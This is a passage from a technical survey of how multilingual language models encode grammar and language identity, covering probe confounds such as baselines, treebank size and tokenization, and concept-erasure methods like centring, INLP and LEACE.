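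More recent probing also suggests that meaning affects how models encode gender. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) used probes to measure how much information about gender could be extracted from mBERT and how well this carried over between language families. They concluded that gender depends on abstract semantic features that many languages share, and that these features become easier to extract in the higher layers. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) examined a model of Persian, which has no grammatical gender. The model's representations gave lower and more variable results for languages with full gender systems. The study suggests that two-gender systems are closer to distinctions such as animacy and natural sex, which a Persian model can still represent.

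In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to isolate grammatical gender. They collected almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French, put them into neutral template sentences, and took the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors. This method gave a purer grammatical direction than trained classifiers did, and templates worked better than sentences from Wikipedia.

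Translations with opposite genders would make a good test of what transfers. The word for milk is feminine in Spanish ("leche") and masculine in French ("lait"). A gender probe trained on Spanish that labels "lait" masculine must be using French grammar, while one that labels it feminine is probably relying on the meaning.

### Agreement in a decoder model

Most of these experiments used encoders. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that in two decoders, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, many of the internal features most important for grammatical categories are shared by several languages. Probe transfer in decoders has been more uneven. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained linear probes on XGLM-1.7B to distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, then tested each probe on the other 16. Accuracy fell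 as syntactic distance between the languages increased, with a correlation of −0.66 across the 272 ordered pairs.

For four of the languages, however, the probe did no better than chance even when tested on the language it was trained on. These four are the source or target in 116 of the 272 pairs. If they are also syntactically distant from the rest, they could produce part of the correlation by themselves.

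## What makes probe scores misleading when languages are compared?

A probe may score lower in one language than in another because the model represents the two differently, or because one test was harder. Treebanks vary in size, subject matter and annotation, and models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before attributing a low score to the model's representations.

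### Label balance and baselines

Suppose a probe for grammatical number scores 90% in language A and 80% in language B. If 85% of the test words in A are singular, always answering "singular" would score 85%. If B's test words are evenly split, the same strategy would score only 50%. The probe for A therefore gains 5 of a possible 15 points over this majority baseline (33%), while the probe for B gains 30 of 50 (60%), so B ranks higher by this measure.

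For a score s and a baseline b, both in percent, the share of the possible gain is

$$\frac{s-b}{100-b}.$$

A high baseline also makes this share less precise. With 200 test words, the standard error of A's score is about 2.1 points, which is 14% of the possible gain. For B it is 2.8 points, or 6% of the possible gain.

Weighted F1 can also be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. It averages the F1 scores of all the labels, weighting each by how often the label occurs. If 95% of the examples have the same label, always choosing that label gives a weighted F1 of 0.93. *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov et al., 2022) used this metric to score 1,927 probing tasks in 104 languages, built from the UD treebanks. Two of the ten categories it lists as best recognised were heavily skewed towards one label.

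For *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 tasks in 42 languages and limited the imbalance. Each task covers one feature of one part of speech in one language, such as the tense of English verbs. No label could be more than three times as common as another, and no target word appeared in both the training and test data. The probes averaged 90.4% on mBERT. How impressive this is depends on the baseline, as these shares calculated from the averages show.

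| Baseline | Accuracy (%) | mBERT's share of the possible gain (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common label | 41.0 | 84 |
| mBERT with random weights throughout | 67.0 | 71 |
| mBERT with trained embeddings and random layers | 73.5 | 64 |
| Small network that reads the sentence letter by letter | 85.0 | 36 |

The small network learned only from the 2,000 training sentences for each task, so spelling alone must reveal many of the answers. Its results also change which features look well encoded in mBERT. mBERT scored 95.8% on the grammatical number of verbs and 88.8% on the case of nouns, but the small network scored 95.1% and 78.9%, so pretraining contributed almost nothing to mBERT's higher score on verbs.

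### Size of the training set

Serikov and colleagues' data range from 79 examples in Akuntsu to more than a million in Latin. A probe with only 79 examples may fail even if the model encodes the feature well. In Acs and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as they increased the training set from 100 sentences to 2,000. The simplest control is to use the same number of examples in every language, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did in their study of subjecthood.

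Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, measured the effect of treebank size. They trained structural probes in 13 languages, with treebanks ranging from 3,664 sentences in Turkish to 48,814 in Russian. On mBERT, the probes attached about 71% of words correctly in Russian and 52% in Turkish. The researchers then cut every treebank to the size of the Turkish one. Accuracy fell at some layers for the largest treebanks, but the overall results hardly changed.

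Treebank size therefore seems to explain little of the gap between Russian and Turkish. This may not hold for very small treebanks, because even the shortened ones had thousands of sentences, and a structural probe learns from every pair of words in each sentence.

The experiment also casts doubt on the claim that probe performance depends largely on treebank size. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, tested a related probe on the same 13 languages. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) make the claim about this probe in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, citing a rank correlation of 0.50 between its scores and treebank size. But languages with large treebanks may do well for other reasons, such as having more pretraining text. Unlike the probe in the experiment, though, the 2022 probe also predicts the type of each link, which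 may take more examples to learn.

Unequal training sets can also make mixing languages look helpful. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* fine-tuned models to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "date" in "went for a date" and "marked this date". The multilingual model was trained on about 122,000 examples and the English one on 15,000. When the researchers gave each model 8,750 examples instead, XLM-R's average accuracy on each of the two main datasets fell by 5.0 points with multilingual training and by 0.6 points with English training.

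The multilingual model had a second advantage because its training data included most of the test languages. The researchers therefore retrained it without the language being tested, again with 8,750 examples. MCL and XL are the two main datasets.

| Tested on | Trained on many other languages (%) | Trained on English (%) | Trained on German (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French (MCL) | 79.0 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
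| French (XL) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
| Hindi | 76.6 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Chinese (MCL) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 75.0 |
| Chinese (XL) | 72.2 | 76.2 | 67.5 |

The study concludes that training on many languages is neither necessary nor inherently beneficial. English alone did at least as well as the mixture, so the claim that multilingual training is unnecessary is well supported. The claim that it has no inherent benefit is less secure, because the mixture beat German in every row and would be a sensible choice for anyone who didn't know beforehand that English was the best source. The researchers suspect that the English examples were of higher quality. Llama 3 also gained more from multilingual training than the other models did. These experiments changed the models' weights, but a probe trained on pooled languages needs the same two controls.

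### Annotation and subject matter

Treebank annotations depend on linguistic theory. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and links it directly to "room". An alternative scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes "has" the root and links "chased" to "from", and "from" to "room". Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on the UD and SUD versions of the same treebanks.

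At layer 7 of mBERT, the probes scored 3 points higher on average with UD than with SUD. Around that layer, the advantage exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese. For Turkish and Basque, scores were higher with SUD, most clearly in the lowest and highest layers and much less around layer 7. The gap between Japanese and Turkish therefore depends on the scheme. The two schemes differ in how they treat prepositions, postpositions and auxiliaries, which make up 39% of the words in the Japanese treebank and 5% in the Turkish one. A fully fine-tuned parser attached 89.6% of words correctly with SUD and 89.9% with UD, so SUD isn't simply harder to learn. A ranking of languages is more convincing if it holds under both schemes.

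A language's average score also depends on which features it has. Acs and colleagues had 13 tasks for Russian and two for English. Finnish and Hungarian have no grammatical gender, so their averages exclude proper noun gender, on which mBERT averaged only 75.6%. Hungarian's average does include noun case, which has 18 labels. Comparing one feature at a time is safer than comparing averages, but only if the labels match.

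Differences in subject matter are harder to remove. Serikov and colleagues warn that a treebank may reflect a single genre or the style of a few writers. Søgaard and colleagues' unsupervised maps between English and Spanish failed when the texts came from different domains. Annotating translations of the same sentences would keep the content constant, but translation can introduce errors, as in the templates used to test factual knowledge.

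### Word pieces and context

A grammatical probe usually needs one vector per word, but tokenizers split many words into several pieces. In Acs and colleagues' data, mBERT's tokenizer averaged 1.7 pieces per word in English and 2.6 in Belarusian. For the words that the probes had to classify, the average across languages was 3.1. The researchers used development data to choose between the first and last piece for each task, and the last piece did better in 98% of tasks. Many of these languages mark grammar with suffixes, so a study that always used the first piece would disadvantage languages with long, heavily split words.

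Even the last piece may not contain the relevant ending. The Turkish word "arabaları" consists of "araba" (car), the plural suffix "lar" and the suffix "ı". If a tokenizer splits it into "araba" and "ları", the last piece includes the plural suffix. If the tokenizer splits it into "arabalar" and "ı", the last piece doesn't, and the probe depends on information that later layers bring in from the first piece.

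*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) compared how single-language tokenizers split words with the boundaries between the words' meaningful parts. The F1 score was 0.56 for Hungarian, 0.47 for Turkish and 0.25 for Finnish, although all three languages build words from chains of suffixes. English scored 0.40 and Portuguese 0.16. A language's type is therefore a poor guide to how a tokenizer will split its words, so researchers need to measure this for each language.

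Languages also differ in where grammatical information appears in a sentence. Acs and colleagues studied this by hiding or shuffling words in both the training and test sentences. The table gives average accuracy over all 247 tasks.

| Change to the sentence | mBERT (%) | XLM-R (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Hide the target word | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Shuffle all the other words | 84.6 | 86.1 |
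| Hide the two words before the target | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Hide the two words after the target | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Hide two words on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 |

These averages conceal large differences between language families. In Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, shuffling the context had almost no effect, but hiding the target word reduced accuracy by more than a fifth. In Hindi and Urdu, hiding the target made little difference, while hiding the next two words reduced accuracy on case by more than a fifth. Hindi nouns take the oblique case only with a postposition, so the word after a noun often reveals its case. Probes for case could therefore score equally well in Finnish and Hindi while relying on different evidence, and transfer between the two languages could fail for that reason.

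### Pretraining text

A model usually represents a language better when it was trained on more text in that language, but the reported amounts of text are misleading. Developers often report them in bytes, and the same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while characters in other scripts take two or more. Chinese needs fewer characters for the same content, which partly offsets the difference.

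Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs divided by the number English needs for the same content. They break it down as

$$\mathrm{BP}_A=\frac{\text{bytes}_A}{\text{characters}_A}\times\frac{\text{characters}_A}{\text{characters}_{E}}\times\frac{\text{characters}_{E}}{\text{bytes}_{E}},$$

where A is the language and E is English. If A takes 3 bytes per character and 1.2 times as many characters as English, and English takes one byte per character, the premium is 3.6. Arnett and colleagues computed premiums for 1,155 languages. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 and Georgian 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian contains about as much as 230 megabytes of English. A study that ignored this would conclude that Georgian scores poorly for its amount of text, and might wrongly blame its grammar.

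Adjusted corpus sizes predicted performance across languages better than reported sizes did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Reported sizes are also inexact, because a corpus in one language usually contains stray text in others.

Matching corpora by byte premium doesn't remove every other difference. Arnett and Bergen (2025) examined why single-language models predict text less well in languages that chain many suffixes together. The gap was no longer significant in models with adjusted training sets (p = 0.077), and Arnett and Bergen attributed the original gap to the amount of data. Poelman and colleagues dispute this, partly because prediction scores aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers and test texts. A p-value of 0.077 is also weak evidence that no gap remains.

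The word-sense study also tested MuRIL, a model pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. Even after fine-tuning on French, German or Chinese, which were not in its pretraining data, it transferred best to Hindi. Pretraining in the target language may therefore matter more than pretraining in the source language. To test this properly, researchers would have to pretrain models on different amounts of the same language.

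### Names, cognates and nonsense sentences

A probe can also transfer by recognising names and cognates, such as "nation" in English and French, without any shared grammatical category. A syntactic probe might learn that "eat" and "apple" often occur together and link them regardless of sentence structure.

Arps and colleagues tested for this second shortcut by creating nonsense versions of treebanks in five languages. They replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with another word that had appeared in the same syntactic position. They also adjusted endings and articles, so that "an apple" would become "a bicycle". Annotators judged 73% of the German sentences, 78% of the English and 87% of the French to be grammatical, compared with between 0% and 36% for an earlier method.

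The researchers trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. The table gives the percentage of words attached correctly for mBERT and for mGPT, a multilingual decoder.

| Language | mBERT, ordinary | mBERT, nonsense | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
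| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

The probes kept most of their accuracy, so they must rely largely on syntax. Accuracy dropped more for mGPT, possibly because each word's vector in a decoder reflects only the words before it. Arabic had the largest drop in both models. The Arabic probes' accuracy on ordinary sentences may have depended more on familiar word combinations, but the Arabic nonsense sentences may also have contained more errors, since the grammaticality ratings didn't cover Arabic.

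None of these probes was trained on one language and tested on another. Using nonsense sentences in such a test would remove familiar word combinations, but not names and cognates, because the replacements are real words from the same treebank. To control for those, researchers would also have to exclude words that look alike in the two languages or use languages with different scripts.

### Related languages as evidence

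Of Acs and colleagues' 247 tasks, 212 are in Indo-European languages, including 79 in Slavic languages. One of their main findings is that the words before the target are more informative than the words after it. This held in 172 tasks, and they tested it with a sign test, which treats the tasks as independent, like separate coin tosses. Ten independent tosses all come up heads about once in a thousand tries, but if ten Slavic languages inherited the same word order from a common ancestor, their agreement is closer to a single toss. Neighbouring languages can also influence one another, and the Slavic results matched geography more closely than ancestry.

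Serikov and colleagues found a strong association between language family and probe performance (p = 0.0005), although they acknowledge that differences in categories or dataset size could explain it. Researchers can account for this by averaging scores within each family before looking for a pattern. Acs and colleagues' 42 languages would then provide ten data points, or five if Indo-European counted as one family. Researchers can also leave out a whole family and check whether the pattern found in the others predicts its scores.

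Counting pairs of languages makes the problem worse because the pairs share languages. Thirteen languages give 156 source-target pairs, but each language appears in 24 of them.

### Choosing the best result afterwards

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that probes from ten source languages all have a true accuracy of 80% in a target language. If each were tested on a separate set of 200 words, the best score would average about 84%. With 2,000 words it would average about 81%, so small test sets exaggerate transfer more. Probes tested on the same words tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

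Choosing the best source language after seeing the scores, as Chi and colleagues did for their figure of 62%, can make languages seem to share more than they do. The choice of source language can affect scores far more than noise does. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' experiments, a fully trained parser predicted both the right link and its type for 93% of Japanese words after training on Japanese, but for only 8% after training on Arabic.

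Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose the layers for their probes using English development data, then kept those layers for all 13 languages. This prevents them from picking the highest-scoring layer for each language, though it may favour English. Acs and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by training each probe on a weighted sum of all layers. To avoid the same problem with source languages, researchers can report the average over every source language, or choose one using separate data before they see the test results.

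### A checklist for reading a result

- What would the most common label, an untrained model and a spelling-based model score in each language?
- Did every probe have the same number of training examples, and are the test sets large enough to distinguish the scores?
- Do the labels mean the same thing in both languages, and do the texts cover similar subjects?
- Which word piece did the probe use, and how often does the tokenizer split words in each language?
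- Could the amount of pretraining text, adjusted for byte premiums, explain the ranking?
- Does transfer survive without shared names and cognates?
- How many language families support the conclusion?
- Did the researchers choose the layer and source language before looking at the test scores?

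## How is the identity of a language encoded, and can it be removed?

Nothing in mBERT's input marks the language, yet a linear classifier can identify the language from mBERT's representations more than 90% of the time. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, proposed that each sentence's vector is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. If the language part is roughly the same for every sentence in a language, it amounts to a constant shift. Researchers can then remove it by subtracting the language's average vector, a step called centring:

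$$h'=h-\mu_L,\qquad \mu_L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i,$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the vectors of n sentences in language L. Differences in meaning should mostly cancel in the average, leaving whatever most sentences have in common, such as frequent function words. Centring doesn't require parallel data, but it does require knowing the language of every sentence.

In a larger study, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) trained classifiers to identify the language of Wikipedia sentences in 73 languages. They also measured how often a sentence's nearest neighbor among 3,000 sentences in another language was its translation, averaged over 30 language pairs. For comparison, they included static word embeddings already aligned across languages, which they tested on 44 languages in the identification task.

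| Vectors | Language identified (%) | After centring (%) | Translation found (%) | After centring (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT | 96.0 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 83.8 |
| XLM-R | 95.0 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Static embeddings | 99.5 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 49.6 |

Centring improved retrieval in every case, so the shift was hiding some of the similarity between translations. But the language was still easy to identify afterwards in both mBERT and XLM-R. The 2019 paper had reported a much larger drop in identification accuracy for mBERT, from 91.9% to 28.5%.

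Neither paper gives separate scores before and after centring for word alignment, the matching of words in a sentence with those in its translation. Libovický and colleagues argued that centring can't affect it because a constant shift changes every distance by the same amount, but this isn't true of the cosine distance they used. As the earlier example of anisotropy showed, a constant shift can greatly change the cosine between two different points while leaving each point's cosine with itself at 1. Even without centring, mBERT aligned English and German words slightly better than two statistical aligners that had learned from a million extra translated sentences (F1 of 0.767 against 0.759).

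### Nullspace projection and LEACE

Researchers also use two methods that erase a property more systematically. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), they train a linear classifier to identify the language from the vectors, then remove the direction it relies on. That classifier can no longer identify the language, but another might by using a different direction, so the researchers train a new classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat. The removed directions together span an estimated language subspace. Each round also removes any other information that lies along the same direction, and the researchers have to decide when to stop.

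*LEACE* (2023) avoids the repetition by proving exactly when linear erasure succeeds. If and only if every language has the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing every vector with its language's average can't increase a linear classifier's expected convex loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

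The method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

LEACE first subtracts the overall average from x and applies a whitening matrix W, which removes correlations between directions and gives them equal variance. P then keeps only the part in the directions correlated with language (at most k − 1 directions for k languages). The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and the last step subtracts it from the original x. Once fitted, LEACE doesn't need language labels to process new text.

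Whitening matters when the language offset isn't perpendicular to the information worth keeping. Suppose the English singular is at (−1, 0) and the plural at (1, 0), while the French singular is at (0, 3) and the plural at (2, 3). The offset between the languages is (1, 3). Removing everything along that direction makes the languages coincide but reduces the distance between singular and plural from 2 to about 1.9. LEACE moves both singulars to (−0.5, 1.5) and both plurals to (1.5, 1.5), so the distance stays at 2.

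The theorem makes mBERT's 85.3% in the table puzzling. Centring also gives every language the same average, so a linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss should learn nothing from centred vectors. The static embeddings fit this prediction, since their 2.3% is one in 44, which is chance. For mBERT, the averages subtracted may not have exactly matched those of the vectors the classifier received, or the classifier's training may not have reached the lowest loss.

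The theorem also concerns loss rather than accuracy, so a linear classifier can still identify the language of most vectors when the two languages have equal averages. Suppose 90% of English vectors are at −1 on some axis and 10% at 9, while 90% of French vectors are at 1 and 10% at −9. Both averages are 0, but a boundary at 0 classifies 90% of the vectors correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks examples. Nonlinear classifiers can also use other differences between the distributions.

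### Separating language from word meaning

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, used INLP to split mBERT's vectors into two perpendicular parts,

$$v=v_{\text{lang}}+v_{\text{lex}}.$$

The language part of a representation lies in the directions that INLP removes, and the lexical part is the rest. The researchers ran 20 rounds of INLP on TED talks in 15 languages, once for the last layer's representations and once for the output embeddings, the vectors that mBERT compares with a representation to predict a word. They then clustered the last-layer vectors and scored how well the clusters matched the languages. The score was 80.5% for the original vectors, 90.4% for the language part and 11.4% for the lexical part.

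Next they removed the language part and looked at mBERT's predictions for words in English sentences. The share of English words among the ten likeliest predictions fell from 78.3% to 41.4%. For "mother", the new predictions included the Russian "мать" and the Greek "μητερα". The predictions' average similarity in meaning to the original word fell only from 0.471 to 0.438, so removing the language part did more than add noise. The single likeliest prediction was still English 86.8% of the time, perhaps because the input included the original word.

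Gonen and colleagues also translated words by swapping the language component of their embeddings. They took an English word's output embedding, subtracted the English average, added the target language's average and looked for the nearest words. The table compares this method with two others, which are finding the nearest neighbours of the unshifted embedding and asking mBERT to fill the blank after "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:".

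| Method | Correct translation first (%) | In the first ten (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unshifted embedding | 3.6 | 24.4 |
| Swap the language averages | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Fill in the blank | 44.9 | 70.3 |

They concluded that mBERT stores most of its translation knowledge in a nonlinear way. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because the swap used only the output embeddings while the prompt used all 12 layers. A linear shift in a middle layer might have done better.

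### The geometry of 88 languages

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined the whole space that each language occupies in XLM-R. For each of 88 languages, they computed the average of 262,000 token vectors and the directions in which those vectors varied most. The median language needed 335 of the 768 dimensions. They then projected vectors onto a language's subspace,

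$$\mathrm{Proj}_A(x)=V_AV_A^{\top}(x-\mu_A)+\mu_A,$$

where the columns of $V_A$ are the directions for language A, and measured how well XLM-R could still predict masked words.

Chang and colleagues found that projecting a language's representations onto its own subspace did little harm, but projecting them onto another language's subspace did a lot. In the middle layers, much of that harm disappeared when they first moved the second subspace to pass through the first language's average. The subspaces in these layers therefore point in similar directions and differ mainly in position, as expected if the languages differ by a constant shift.

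A direct comparison agreed, with two centred subspaces in layers 6 to 11 differing on average by the equivalent of a rotation of less than 5°. This figure can't be compared with the 54° to 62° that Chi and colleagues found between syntactic subspaces, because Chang and colleagues' measure is very sensitive to small rotations. Tilting a high-variance direction slightly towards one with almost no variance multiplies the variance there many times.

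Chang and colleagues shifted a model's predictions from language A toward language B by projecting A's vectors onto B's subspace and adding the difference between the two languages' average vectors. The share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share from A's fell from 75% to 21%.

They then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the axes that best separate labelled groups. Grouping by language gave language-sensitive axes, along which related languages clustered loosely. When the groups were parts of speech, nouns, verbs and adjectives separated along the axes in much the same way in every language. Axes for a token's position in the text were also language-neutral, but that is weaker evidence because XLM-R receives positions in the same form for all languages, whereas it must infer parts of speech.

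A language's average representation may include more than its identity. Chang and colleagues warn that the texts in different languages cover different topics. If one language's corpus consisted mostly of religious texts, centring would remove some religious content along with the language's identity. Their sample was also narrow, since 52 of the 88 languages were Indo-European.

### Neurons that switch the output language

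In a decoder, removing the language from the representations could also damage the output. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons inside the layers that respond to one language. They ran 500 texts in each of six languages through XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 models and, for each language, ranked the neurons by how well their average output distinguished it from the other five. They selected the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons for each language, since an unusually low output can also identify a language.

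Most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers. Any two languages shared fewer than 5% of them, but in the smallest XGLM model this was still more than two random sets would share. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons would have about 18 in common, and the observed overlaps ranged from 21 to 93. The overlap expected by chance would be higher than 18, though, if the random sets were concentrated in the same few layers.

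Kojima and colleagues then fixed the selected neurons at their median values for a target language and had the models write text without a prompt. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 14.5 | 35.7 |

The weaker effect in Llama 2 may reflect its training text, which was about 90% English. French rose only from 2% to 7%.

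Tang and colleagues (2024) selected neurons by entropy. For each neuron, they estimated how often it is active in each language and rescaled these frequencies to sum to 1. With $q_l$ as the result for language l, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_l q_l\log q_l.$$

With four languages, H is about 1.39 for a neuron that is equally active in all of them and 0 for one that is active in only one. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tang's group also found the selective neurons mainly in early and late layers and used them to change the output language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), however, found these neurons mostly in the later layers of the newer models Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse.

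### Are language directions separable?

Adding a vector for a language is a simpler way to control the output, but it might also affect related languages. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested this in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 pairs among eight languages, they averaged the differences between the output embeddings of words and their translations. They compared the resulting directions with an adjusted dot product,

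$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle=\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma',$$

where Σ is the covariance of the output embeddings over the whole vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors before taking an ordinary dot product.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that directions in a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular anyway, so the pattern of exceptions is better evidence of structure than the low overlap itself. Some of the overlap came from spelling conventions. For instance, directions involving German, which capitalises all its nouns, overlapped with one for capitalisation.

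Adding these vectors made individual words in the target language more probable, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. The researchers tried a limited range of layers and strengths, so stronger interventions might still work.

### Language or script?

A neuron that responds only to Hindi may be responding to the Devanagari script. To test this, Verma and colleagues converted parallel sentences in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters and used entropy to select the language-associated units again. They measured the overlap between the original and new sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

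In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap in units between the original and romanised versions of a language was usually below 0.3. Overlap between the romanised text and English was close to zero, even though they share an alphabet. Shuffling the words had much less effect, and the overlap with the original text often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, although these larger models could translate romanised text fairly well.

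The script-dependent units also influence the output. When Verma and colleagues took the units found only for Hindi in its native script and set them to the average values they take on English text, Llama-3.2-1B switched to English.

These results are good evidence that much of what researchers call language identity is script identity. They are weaker evidence for the title's claim that models encode script "over linguistic structure". The entropy measure selects units that distinguish one language from the rest, and script is often the easiest way to do that. It would miss units that encode meaning or grammar the same way across many languages, however important they were. Shuffling is also a mild test, since a reader can recognise French from its words in any order. Language identity can't be only script, because Marinov and colleagues found distinct directions for eight languages that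 all use the Latin alphabet.

### When erasing the language changes nothing

In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a readable language direction harms performance, particularly in languages with little training text. They used two models that match images with captions, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2. A linear classifier identified a caption's language over 99% of the time, and LEACE reduced this to 3–5%, below the 7.7% expected by chance. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images for which the model ranked the right caption first, for six languages with plenty of training text and five with little, such as Swahili and Bengali.

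| Change to the caption vectors | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Erase language with LEACE | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| Remove 12 random directions | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

Erasing the language with LEACE made no more difference than removing random directions. But when Han and colleagues averaged the vectors of the same caption in the six high-resource languages, MetaCLIP-2's score rose from 78.1% to 95.5%. Averaging probably helps by combining six descriptions of the same image and cancelling the errors in each. If it worked by cancelling the language directions instead, LEACE should have produced a similar gain.

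A simpler reason to expect little from LEACE here is that, if all the candidate captions are in one language, a constant shift adds the same amount to each caption's dot product with the image and leaves their ranking unchanged. In Libovický and colleagues' retrieval test, the query was a sentence with its own language shift, which could favour some candidates over others. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither can be used to predict whether removing language identity will help in a different task.

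Han and colleagues instead attribute the gap to captions in different languages diverging as they pass through the layers. They replaced the vector that summarises a Swahili caption with the one from its English translation, three blocks before the end of MetaCLIP-2's text encoder. The Swahili score rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost matching the English score of 69.4%. Using the vector from an unrelated English caption reduced the average for the low-resource languages from 44.1% to 7.7%, so the gain depended on the caption's content.

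The replacement supplies the caption's meaning as well as its English form. The Swahili vector might have contained the same meaning in a form that the later layers couldn't use, or the earlier layers might have failed to extract that meaning from the caption. A probe trained on Swahili vectors to predict what the image shows would help distinguish these explanations.

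## Do models encode the typology of languages?

Typology is the set of structural features by which linguists classify whole languages, such as whether the object comes before the verb. The studies of transfer used these features to measure the distance between languages, while typological probing trains a classifier to predict them. It is hard to test whether a model encodes typology this way, because the label is the same for every sentence in a language, so a classifier that recognises Turkish can easily learn that Turkish puts the object before the verb.

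### The databases

Most of the labels come from the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), which linguists compiled from published grammars. It covers 192 features, such as the order of adjective and noun, and gives each language at most one value per feature ("adjective–noun" for English). *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) counts 76,475 values for 2,660 languages, so about 85% of the table is empty. Coverage also varies by language. *Predicting Typological Features in WALS using Language Embeddings and Conditional Probabilities* (Vastl, Zeman and Rosa, 2020) used a training set from WALS in which English had values for 159 features and the median language had values for 28.

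URIEL combines WALS with other databases and turns the features into yes-or-no questions, which can produce contradictions. For example, WALS lists German as having no dominant order of object and verb, so URIEL has "yes" both for objects before the verb and for objects after it. Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, left such languages out. They also found that URIEL wrongly lists Serbian as having postpositions instead of prepositions.

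### One vector per language

Östling and Tiedemann (2016), in *Continuous multilinguality with language vectors*, trained a single network to predict the next letter in 1,303 Bible translations covering 990 languages. The network also received a vector for each language, learned during training. Nothing in the input showed which languages were related, yet clustering the Germanic vectors produced a tree close to the one linguists have drawn. The network predicted the King James Bible of 1611 best with a vector about halfway between those for Middle and Modern English.

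These language vectors, or language embeddings, have to identify the input language for the network, but random vectors could do that too. If they encode word order, the vectors of languages that put the object first should share a feature that other languages' vectors lack.

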